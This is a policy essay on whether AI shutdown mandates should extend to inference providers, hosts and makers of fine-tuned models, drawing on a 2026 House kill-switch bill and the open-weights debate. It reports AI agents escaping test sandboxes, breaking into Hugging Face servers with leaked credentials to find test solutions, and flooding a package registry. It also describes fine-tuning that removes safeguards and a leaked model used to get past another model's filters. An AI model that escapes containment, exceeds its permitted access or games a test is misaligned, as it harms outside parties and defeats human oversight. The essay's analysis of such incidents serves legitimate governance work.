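# Whether AI Shutdown Mandates Could Extend to Inference Providers and Hosts of Fine-Tuned Models

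## Who runs an AI model and what a shutdown order asks

An AI kill switch is a way of stopping an AI model that people are already using, though it is not a physical switch. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), a company would disable or throttle the technical processes that keep the model running.

Proposals for a mandatory kill switch usually put the duty on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. But often one company trains a model and another runs it. Cloud platforms resell models, specialised firms serve models that others have published, and small companies adapt published models and sell their own versions. Lawmakers who want to mandate a kill switch therefore have to decide whether the mandate should cover these companies too.

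### From training to use

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights set how strongly each part of the model's network acts on the next, and they hold what the model has learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound during pre-training, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it.

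Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data. One example from the same report is training a general-purpose model further on a large collection of radiological images. Fine-tuning is far cheaper than pre-training. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they generated with a stronger model. The result is a derivative model, a new set of weights with most of the original model's abilities. The company that holds it may never have dealt with the original developer.

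Inference is the use of a trained model. A person types a request, and chips run it through the model's weights to produce an answer. Unlike a training run, which ends, inference can continue for as long as anyone keeps the weights loaded on a machine. Shutting down a model mostly means stopping inference.

Who can run inference on a model depends on how its developer releases it. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change a model with open weights, but outsiders can use a model with closed weights only through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers.

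Several companies can hold or run copies of the same open-weight model. The developer trains it, on its own chips or on chips rented from a compute provider, and at first holds the only copy. The developer then uploads the weights to a repository, a site such as Hugging Face's hub that stores model files for download. The repository now has a copy too, though it doesn't need to run the model to store it. A medical software company might then download the file and fine-tune the model on X-ray images, producing weights that exist nowhere else. If the company has no chips of its own, it can give those weights to a host, meaning any company that runs a model for others, or it can rent processors and run the model itself. If it rents processors, the compute provider controls the hardware but may not know which model is on it.

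Customers may reach hosts through a router, a service that passes each request to one of several hosts. The router doesn't need a copy of the weights. The radiologist uses an application, whose maker may control neither the weights nor the machines that run the model.

One company can fill several of these roles. Together AI is an inference provider, meaning that it runs models, often ones it did not train, and sells access to them. Its *The Open Source AI Stack* lists ready-made access to open-weight models, hosting for customers' own models, fine-tuning, storage for weights, and rental of chip clusters. The models offered include versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, along with an open-weight model from OpenAI. How much such a company knows about the model on its chips presumably varies by product, since it knows what is in its own catalogue but may know very little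 about what a customer does on a rented cluster.

### Who is able to stop it

A shutdown order is easy to carry out for a closed model that only its developer serves, because one company has the weights, the machines and the customer accounts. When that company stops inference, the model stops running everywhere, unless somebody has stolen a copy.

When a cloud platform resells a closed model, the weights may sit on the platform's machines, and the customer may have an account only with the platform. The developer may have a contractual right to withdraw the model, but someone still has to carry out the withdrawal on another company's hardware. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, advised developers to be careful where partner companies have access to model weights, and to write the possibility of later restrictions into their contracts with downstream users.

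When several inference providers serve an open-weight model, no single company can end the service. The developer can close its own API and ask the repository to take down the weights, but each provider still has its own copy, machines and customers. If one provider stops, a router can send its traffic to the others.

A small company's fine-tuned version is the hardest to detect from outside. The original developer may not know it exists, and its name and weights may differ from the original's. The small company and whoever runs the hardware for it can stop it most reliably. Bengio and colleagues list system shutdown among the actions available to a deployer, the company that puts an AI system into service, which is often but not always the developer.

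### The capability duty and the shutdown order

People use "kill switch" for two different obligations. A capability duty is a standing duty to be able to stop a model. A shutdown order is a government instruction to stop or restrict a particular model now. Fire safety law similarly distinguishes between requiring every theatre to have working exits and letting an officer order one theatre to evacuate in an emergency.

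The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has yet to pass, contains both duties. Under the capability duty, a covered company would have to maintain the technical means to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. This duty would apply at all times, even if nothing ever went wrong.

A shutdown order could come only after the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a type of incident listed in the bill had occurred. The company named in the order would have to take the required action, preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied, which the department would then verify. An operator that was notified but not named in the order would not itself be under instruction to do anything.

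A government can also issue an order when a company has no legal duty to maintain a shutdown capability. About a month before the OpenAI incident described below, the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). No federal rule required Anthropic to keep a shutdown mechanism ready. The bill's sponsors complained in a press release that the department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to do this (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

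The distinction matters to hosts because the two duties require different work. To obey a shutdown order, a host mainly has to know which model the government means and find it on its machines. A duty to maintain shutdown capability requires it to build and test controls before any order arrives, possibly for every model in its catalogue, including the many that will never cause trouble.

### Measures short of a full shutdown

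Neither obligation has to be all or nothing. O'Brien and colleagues sorted a developer's options into limits on users, on frequency of access, on capabilities and on permitted uses, with full shutdown as the last resort. They called these measures deployment corrections. The House bill uses the same term, and directs the Secretary to consider requiring a graduated set of measures that match the severity and urgency of the risk. The main steps between normal service and shutdown are these:

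- Suspending an account. The company blocks one customer, or one pattern of use, and everyone else carries on.
- Throttling. The company slows the model's output, limits how much each user can ask of it, or gives it fewer chips.
- Disabling a capability. The model keeps running without some function, or with a filter that blocks a class of answers.
- Reverting. An operation that depends on the model moves to a backup system or to an earlier version.
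- Suspending the model. The company takes the whole model out of service for a time.

O'Brien and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show why the middle steps are useful. A company raises the number of prompts that customers can send per hour. Users discover that they can now build agents, programs in which the model acts on its own over many steps, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved as safety-critical, such as emergency services. Some months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its tracking, it lifts the limit again, without having had to switch the model off.

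The word "shutdown" is imprecise. For O'Brien and colleagues, it can mean removing a model from the market or destroying it. The House bill doesn't define the term, but it would require a company under an order to preserve the model's weights, so the drafters cannot have meant deleting them. The model would stop responding but could in principle be restarted.

O'Brien and colleagues designed the whole toolbox for models behind an interface that the developer or another upstream company controls, and they considered the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. When a copy runs on somebody else's machines, the developer cannot throttle it but the host often can, which is the practical reason for asking whether the duty should extend to the host.

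### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The question became pressing in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into computer systems. It ran the tests without the filters that block high-risk cyber activity in its public products. The models were supposed to stay inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents instead exploited flaws in a server that supplied software packages, reached the internet through it, and looked for solutions to the test. From July 11, they used leaked credentials and previously unknown security flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the activity.

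Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) states that the company could not tell whether the attacker was using a hosted or an open-weight model. On July 20, OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack, and it announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Between July 16 and July 20, even a government with full power to order a shutdown would probably not have known where to send the order.

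Once OpenAI knew, it easily stopped the research model by deactivating it, encrypting it and restricting researchers' access. That was enough because the model was for internal use only, so there were no outside hosts to track down.

When Hugging Face responded to the attack, its staff first tried to analyse it with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. That copy would have kept working even if Z.ai had shut down. This independence helped the defenders, but an attacker with a copy of an open-weight model would have it too. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

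On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Press reports, including Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), linked the two events, and the incident drew attention to the bill. But the text on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of July 13, three days before Hugging Face said anything in public. That date suggests a looser link than the timing of the bill's introduction implies, and it weakens the concern, raised in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident".

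### The question and four answers to it

A government that wants the power to stop a dangerous model has to decide which companies must be able to stop it and which must obey an order to do so.

Many supporters of the bill talk as though shutdown orders concerned only developers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill for placing the duty on "the largest AI developers". In an interview reported in CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu argued that the bill was urgent because advanced closed-weight models were already breaking into other companies. A few developers control those models, so if those are the models to worry about, a duty on hundreds of hosts would add cost for little gain.

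Others oppose any mandate. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that such a law was very unlikely to help the government solve cyber intrusions quickly. He also expects companies to meet the legal standard and then stop competing on safety.

A third position is that the duty should also apply to hosts, because the company that runs the hardware can stop a model even where the developer cannot, and because an order that binds only one of several hosts leaves the others serving the same weights.

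The remaining view is that control has to come before release. Once the weights are public, no order can recall every copy, so the decision that matters is whether to publish them. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues similarly made keeping control over who can access the model their first recommendation to frontier developers.

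## The case against extending shutdown duties to hosts

Some opponents of a shutdown duty for hosts would put the duty on frontier developers alone, while others want no mandate for anybody. Both positions rest on factual claims about how AI incidents start and who can stop them, and several of those claims can be checked against the events of 2026.

### Why the duty might stop at developers

Ted Lieu argued in August that closed-weight models were the ones breaking into other companies, and recent events supported him. CNBC noted that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked outside companies during cybersecurity tests. In Anthropic's case, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, and the models had been told they were in a simulation. None of these incidents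 happened while a host was serving published weights to the public. A government that wants to be able to shut down the models that have escaped could therefore start with a handful of laboratories.

This argument depends on incidents happening only at the companies that build the models, but at least one has already happened elsewhere. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, lists the UK's AI Security Institute among the organisations that announced serious containment failures in the summer. The institute is a government body that tests companies' models, so an organisation can evidently lose control of an AI agent without being a frontier developer. Laboratories also run the riskiest tests and have staff watching for failures, while a small host might never notice one. The public record therefore probably overstates the laboratories' share of incidents, though nobody knows by how much.

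AI experts believe open models are only months behind the best closed ones, according to CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026). If they are right, a rule built around today's closed models could be out of date soon after Congress passes it.

Lieu told CNBC that his bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models, though he didn't rule out bringing them into an "alert system" later. He called them a difficult problem because you can't really work with a company to fix a model that people have already downloaded and changed. That is a good reason not to expect much from the original developer, but it has little bearing on a host, which can stop the copy in its own data centre even if the developer can't fix the model.

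Another argument for a developers-only rule is expertise. Stopping a failure requires noticing it first, and the developer of a closed model sees the traffic on its own service. It also knows how the model behaved in training and earlier tests, so it should be better than an outside host at telling a dangerous failure from a strange request. CNN similarly says that developers of closed models keep complete control over them and can monitor misuse.

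How far this argument applies depends on who holds the activity records. When an open-weight model runs on somebody else's servers, the developer has no records to look at, but the host may have them. Expertise doesn't guarantee speed either, as OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents in the July attack on Hugging Face.

Supervision is also easier when the rules cover fewer companies. A government department can inspect a few large developers, watch them test their shutdown switches and learn whom to contact in an emergency. It would struggle to do the same for every company that rents chips and serves models. Large developers can also survive the penalties in Lieu's bill, but a small host probably could not survive a week of them. Reason puts the penalties at up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order.

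The argument for a short list assumes that dangerous capabilities will stay with a few developers, which the progress of open models puts in doubt. Lawmakers could also keep the list short while adding the largest cloud platforms and inference providers and leaving off small hosts. The mandate would miss some copies, but regulators would still have a manageable number of companies to supervise.

### The July 2026 letters on open weights

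The remaining argument for limiting shutdown duties to developers is that duties on hosts would fall on small companies and discourage developers from publishing weights. This argument draws on a larger dispute about open models. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that CNBC reported was quickly catching up with American frontier models. Officials in Washington began to discuss restrictions, and within a week the White House had received two letters of protest.

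The Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, argued on July 22 that restricting foreign models would weaken American start-ups and could hand the largest AI companies a monopoly. It made the argument in a letter to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The newsletter AI Central counts 179 start-ups behind the letter, while The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* puts the number at more than 200. Many of the association's members rely on open-weight models because they cost less than access to frontier models, so AI Central describes the issue as one of commercial survival for them.

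A coalition led by much larger companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" on July 24. Its 25 initial signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several open-source organisations. Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. The Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan noted in Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026) that Amazon and Apple had not signed either.

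OpenAI signed almost at once and was among the 32 signatories listed in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), published the next day. Within two weeks the list had passed 270, according to AI Central, and Anthropic still wasn't on it. Google apparently signed too, since *Победа открытых весов*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, includes it among the later signatories.

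The letter's economic argument is that open weights let a university or a start-up build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task, according to the text in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026). Customers can also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The coalition also argued on security grounds, in Xinhua's summary, that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a world with only a few closed models has single points of failure. Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open-weight model during the July attack fits the security argument well.

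Both letters argued against bans and early restrictions on open models, whereas a duty to be able to stop a model leaves the weights free to download and the host free to serve them. The letters support a case against host duties only if the duty would cost hosts so much that they would drop open models and developers would see less point in publishing them. That could happen if every small host had to build the same controls as a large cloud platform, but it seems much less likely if the law exempts small hosts or requires less of them.

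The coalition also weakened the developers-only position by acknowledging that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the original developer has no control over the weights after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. If so, a shutdown duty that binds only the developer will do very little about a published model. Someone who accepts the letter's account can argue that nobody should have to stop open-weight models, or that hosts should, but not that a developers-only duty deals with them.

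Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft sells cloud services, so both gain when more companies run their own models. Wang also found some double counting on the list. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group, signed the letter, and so did Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, the two investment firms that had led the group's founding. None of this makes the arguments wrong, but the number of signatories is weak evidence for them.

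Anthropic has commercial interests of its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the coalition on July 27, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. According to AI Central, he asked for tighter chip export controls, action against companies that copy closed models by training on their outputs, and mandatory safety testing for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

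### The August decision on vetting

The federal government seemed to side with the open-weight coalition a few days later. On August 4, White House officials told AI companies in a closed-door meeting that the administration's new safety framework would not subject open-weight models to government testing, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's unnamed sources gave the same account but said the exclusion would hold "at least for now". The White House did not respond to CNN.

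CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed the administration had finalised a voluntary framework and would discuss it with industry, but gave no details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework as of September 10. The claim that officials exempted open models therefore rests on anonymous accounts, which agree with one another but could not be checked against a public text.

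The government has published the order that called for the framework, Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. The order sets the terms of the programme, but it was signed two months before the meeting, so it can't confirm what officials decided in August. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* explains that developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before a wider release. Whether a model qualifies depends on a classified benchmark. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

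The exemption therefore spares open-weight developers a review that no developer was required to undergo. It also concerns testing before release, whereas a kill switch stops a model after release. An official could easily think that testing Chinese open-weight models is impractical and still want American hosts to be able to switch them off. Kommersant attributes the exemption to the coalition's campaign, and the timing is consistent with that but doesn't prove it.

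Sean Cairncross, the administration's National Cyber Director, said at a conference in Las Vegas that open-source AI has a "tremendous role" to play, and that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. In the remarks quoted by The Straits Times, he objected to regulation in general, so his position is closer to opposing any shutdown mandate than to supporting one for developers.

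### Thierer's case against any mandate

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects to a federal kill switch, regardless of who has to install it. He accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems, but in an interview with Reason he doubted that a government could use such a law fast enough to respond to a cyber intrusion.

Recent incidents give him some support. In the July attack, officials would not have known whom to order to shut down until OpenAI recognised its own agents, and by then OpenAI needed no order to act. In May, more than 2,000 malicious packages flooded RubyGems, a software registry, and researchers attributed them to a swarm of OpenAI agents. The TechRadar article, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, similarly argues that no shutdown power would have prevented that flood or Anthropic's testing failures, because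 both came from poor configuration and monitoring.

A kill switch should be judged by whether it could cut an incident short, though, rather than by whether it could prevent one, and that varies by case. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes a criminal who uses a commercial model from an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge. Blocking an account or an internet address may be enough to stop the criminal, but stopping the escaped agent may require different companies to take several broader measures at once. Thierer's doubt is strongest for the escaped agent, but that is also where preparation would help most.

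Relying on voluntary action also has a weakness, because a company may refuse. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined what American authorities could do if they had to stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly within the law. If a company did not act on its own, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Even a lawful power cut might fail, because on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. This supports having some mandate, but it doesn't vindicate the current bills, which Colgan and colleagues criticise for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

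Thierer argues that companies would settle for the legal minimum, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety". A mandate would lower safety in this way only if companies already did more than it required and were willing to cut back once it passed. He gives no example of an AI company cutting back like this. Lieu compares his bill to crash testing for cars, and car makers who have to pass those tests still advertise safety features beyond the legal minimum. The worry may apply better to hosts than to developers, since a small host with thin margins has little reason to do more than the law requires.

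He also fears that companies in countries without such rules would gain an advantage. American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, he points out, so a mandate could burden only American developers. Reason's article adds the example of commercial drones, where the United States required years of approvals while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market.

The comparison holds only if a kill switch would delay products as drone approvals did. Lieu says it would not, because the duty applies once a model is complete and does not affect how companies build it. The point about China supports extending the duty to hosts, because American law can reach an American company that serves Moonshot's model from a data centre in Virginia, even if it cannot reach Moonshot's engineers in Beijing.

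The British government made a broader version of the same objection when it rejected a kill-switch amendment from Lord Clement-Jones. According to TechRadar, it argued that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. This is true and limits what any national rule can achieve, but it isn't a reason to leave a dangerous model running on domestic servers.

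### The risk of misuse

Thierer thinks a kill-switch law is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. He calls a government switch over any communications technology extraordinarily dangerous if officials abuse it, and raises free-speech concerns under the First Amendment. Reason reports that lawmakers proposed an "internet kill switch" in 2010 and abandoned it, partly because of concerns about free speech.

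This objection has the best recent evidence of any against a mandate. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at that scale, so it had to switch the models off for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that British customers lost access without warning.

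Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration, having sued after the Defense Department labelled it a supply chain risk earlier in the year. Trump's June order raised a related concern for Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He warned in an interview with The Register that giving officials a say in who receives new models could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. A company in Anthropic's position would understandably be nervous about a new shutdown power, though none of this proves that the export order was retaliation.

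Rozenshtein draws a different lesson from the same order. In his view, the government already has enormous power over frontier AI but lacks a coherent legal standard for using it. Refusing to pass a kill-switch law would leave things that way. A well-written law could specify what has to happen before an official may act and how long an order lasts. But a new statute doesn't automatically replace an old one. Unless Congress also restricted the use of export controls for this purpose, officials could choose whichever power had the weaker conditions.

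Even people worried about emergency powers have suggested what those conditions might be. State emergency laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and some let governors commandeer private property. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* proposes that governors be required to have objective, verifiable findings before declaring an AI emergency, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within, say, 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and fresh evidence. A governor could still act in the first hours of a crisis.

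### Who decides, what goes off and when

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier begin with the public alarm that followed the summer's incidents. They cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. They write that lawmakers want kill switches in response, but that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. How strong this objection is depends on whether the proposals really leave these questions open.

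The House bill would have the Secretary of Homeland Security decide on shutdowns. But the Commerce Department has already shut down models under another law, and a governor might try to do so under a third, so a host could conceivably receive conflicting instructions. Congress could fix this by putting one official in charge, although states might oppose this.

It is harder to define what an order would shut off. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a hardware-level intervention can mean disconnecting one chip or an entire data centre, and that broader measures cause more collateral damage. The June order shows that a narrow instruction can have a broad effect. Commerce asked for the removal of foreign users, but everyone lost the models because the company had no way to cut off only those users. A duty to build finer controls in advance would be a sensible response, which is an argument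 for a capability duty.

The House bill requires one of several listed types of incident to justify a shutdown, which is more than Commerce needed in June. The list still leaves room for judgement about severity, and it doesn't settle whether an incident involving one copy of a model justifies stopping the others.

That gap matters much more once the law covers hosts. Suppose criminals misuse an open-weight model on one provider's servers, while a medical software company runs its own fine-tuned version elsewhere to read X-rays. An order against "the model" might shut down both, even though nobody misused the medical company's version. The best answer comes from Feldgoise and colleagues, who would have officials find the source of the incident, identify the least disruptive measure that would end it, and determine who controls that measure. In this example, the provider serving the criminals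 controls it, and that provider is a host that may have had no part in training the model.

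## The case for reaching every company that runs the model

In the X-ray example, the host serving the criminals was the company best placed to end the misuse. People who want shutdown duties to cover hosts would generalize from this and place the duty on whoever is able to stop the model. The researchers whose work comes closest to this position give it some support, but they also have reservations and mostly stop short of recommending it.

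### Who holds the switch

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer turn the model off. In his July 27 reply to the open-weight coalition, published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that a company cannot withdraw weights once it has released them, and that it is very difficult to add safeguards or monitor how people use the model.

In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues considered what to do when a developer has published a model's weights or somebody has leaked or stolen them. They would have cloud compute providers find out after an incident who was running the model, and shut it down. They reasoned that most large AI services run on clusters owned by cloud companies, partly because large models need a lot of memory and computing is usually cheapest there. The authorities may therefore be able to find the company that controls the machines even if they can't find the person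 who deployed the model. O'Brien and colleagues compared this with websites that sell illegal drugs, whose operators often stay anonymous while the authorities shut down the servers.

One of their hypothetical scenarios shows what can happen when nobody has this job. The weights of a powerful model leak, and people use the leaked model to get past the safety filters on a stronger closed model, which then gives out dangerous biological information. The closed model's developer withdraws it, trains better defences using a copy of the leaked model, and later restores it. Nobody stops the leaked model, although it made the attack possible. A government with power over hosts could have ordered them to stop serving it. The order would not have reached private copies, but people without the hardware to run the model themselves would have lost access.

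The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives appears to have taken its graduated measures from this work, judging by the shared term "deployment corrections". It also lists reducing the computing power allotted to a model, which O'Brien and colleagues did not include in their table of options. For a published model, the host or the compute provider would have to do this. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends the same corrections to frontier developers, along with continuous logging and thresholds for deciding when to act. A host that took on the duty would presumably need the logging and the thresholds too.

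### Changes after the developer's last check

A developer can test only the model it has, and a modified version may later cause trouble. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, call anyone who modifies another developer's model a "downstream developer" and warn that such changes can undermine rules aimed at the original developer. For instance, a laboratory might train its model to refuse requests for help with acquiring chemical weapons, and a downstream developer might then train it to stop refusing.

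They cite several experiments from 2023 and 2024 that support this concern. Gade and colleagues used fine-tuning to undo the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 at low cost, and the model kept most of its abilities. Halawi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to get GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, despite defences that included inspecting the training data.

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets could also weaken a model's safeguards, both in open models and in models available only through an API. This is the most important result for ordinary businesses. A medical software company that fine-tunes a model on X-ray images might therefore weaken the model's safeguards without meaning to, and might not notice.

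Fine-tuning can also make a model more capable. Davidson and colleagues studied several ways to improve a finished model, including fine-tuning, teaching it to use tools such as a web browser, and turning it into an agent. For each, they estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most of the methods were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and many to more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

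Suppose a developer spends $40 million on computing to train a model, and someone else then spends less than $400,000 fine-tuning it to match a $200 million model on a particular benchmark. A law that used training cost to decide which models were dangerous could easily miss the fine-tuned model.

These experiments show that a model's risk can change after release, but not how often it does. The models are now several generations old, and a better benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a greater ability to do harm. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that verifiable examples of real harm by downstream developers are "surprisingly scarce". They suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm, and because news reports tend to focus on the misuse of an AI system without looking into whether anyone had modified the underlying model.

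This uncertainty is a better argument against making companies certify fine-tuned models as safe than against making them able to switch the models off. A company has to foresee what could go wrong before it can certify a model, but to switch one off it mainly needs to know where the model is running.

### The incentive to publish weights

A shutdown duty that applied only to developers would also give them a reason to publish their weights. A developer that sold access through its own API would have to maintain shutdown controls and would face daily fines if it ignored an order. Another developer with an equally capable model could publish its weights and close its API, and ten hosts could begin selling access to the model. That developer would no longer be running the model, and the hosts would have no duty to shut it down. Customers could still buy the same capability, probably at a lower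 price because nobody would have to pay for compliance.

Williams and colleagues describe a similar way around the rules. If a law banned only the original developer from training on certain data, the developer could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on that data. O'Brien and colleagues worry about competition more generally. A cautious company that withdraws a model may lose customers to a less cautious one, and an open-weight model may soon match the withdrawn model.

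It is hard to say how many developers would publish their weights to avoid a shutdown duty. They would lose much of their income from selling access, which for a leading laboratory is surely worth far more than the cost of a shutdown system. Avoiding the duty would matter more to a company that was undecided about publishing and earned its money elsewhere, such as from chips or advertising. This is still a prediction, because Congress has not passed a shutdown duty. But even if no developer tried to avoid the rule, customers could move to unregulated hosts because those hosts would have lower costs.

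### Reservations about regulating downstream

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance rather than regulating everyone who modifies a model. They think any rules for the original developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models. They would have governments impose direct duties on some downstream developers only if these steps proved insufficient.

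They are cautious partly because so many people are involved. Hugging Face's hub reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models when they wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of other models. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. The cost of complying would fall hardest on small firms. Some might leave the market, and others might ignore the law because they thought the regulator was unlikely to catch them. Many downstream developers also know too little about the original model to find or fix the risks they have created.

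To limit the number of regulated companies, Williams and colleagues suggest first checking whether the original model is regulated. If it isn't, the downstream developer has no extra duties. If it is, the regulator asks whether the downstream developer knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had other reasons to believe its changes could have created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a large improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, or the use of a lot of computing power.

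The X-ray company would probably have no obligations under this test, but a company that sold the same model with its refusals trained away would have to register with the regulator and show either that its changes had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had taken effective measures against that risk.

None of this is a shutdown duty, although a register would help a government know where to send an order. Williams and colleagues also limited their study to companies that modify models, excluding those that use a model as it is. They suggested that future research examine whether to regulate model hubs and hosting providers.

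Their worry about numbers applies less to hosts than to downstream developers. The 18,000 organisations on Azure were all customers of one service, so Microsoft could presumably have cut off any of them. A duty on large hosts could reach thousands of modified models without requiring each small firm to build its own shutdown system. It would still miss firms that run models on their own machines.

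### Testing models before release

Some people who worry about open-weight models would prefer to act before release, because a shutdown order may reach a host too late. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who has obtained a design for a dangerous pathogen and circulated it widely. Blocking the user's account cannot undo that, but further restrictions might stop someone else from doing the same.

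Amodei put more weight on this earlier stage in his July 27 statement. His greatest concern was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models might have serious alignment problems, meaning they might act against their developers' intentions.

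Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Amodei's three proposals as narrower than a ban. Two of them, chip controls and action against copying, mainly respond to the threat from authoritarian governments. The third, mandatory testing of both open and closed models, is meant to address misuse and alignment problems. Developers would have to test for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Amodei welcomed recent industry proposals that would apply such tests regardless of a model's country of origin and exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

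Amodei wanted the tests to establish whether open models were more dangerous and whether developers could reduce the danger. He mentioned research by Anthropic and another company, AE Studio, on training methods that might make open-weight models safer. But he doubted the claim in the open letter published by Microsoft (2026) and others that open models strengthen defenders. In biology he feared the opposite, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

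Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that the venture capitalist David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, often by exempting firms with low revenue or small training budgets. AI Central observes that his July proposals matched Anthropic's commercial position. That criticism is most convincing for the measures on chips and copying, which protect leading laboratories' investment in training. The testing requirement would also apply to Anthropic's own models.

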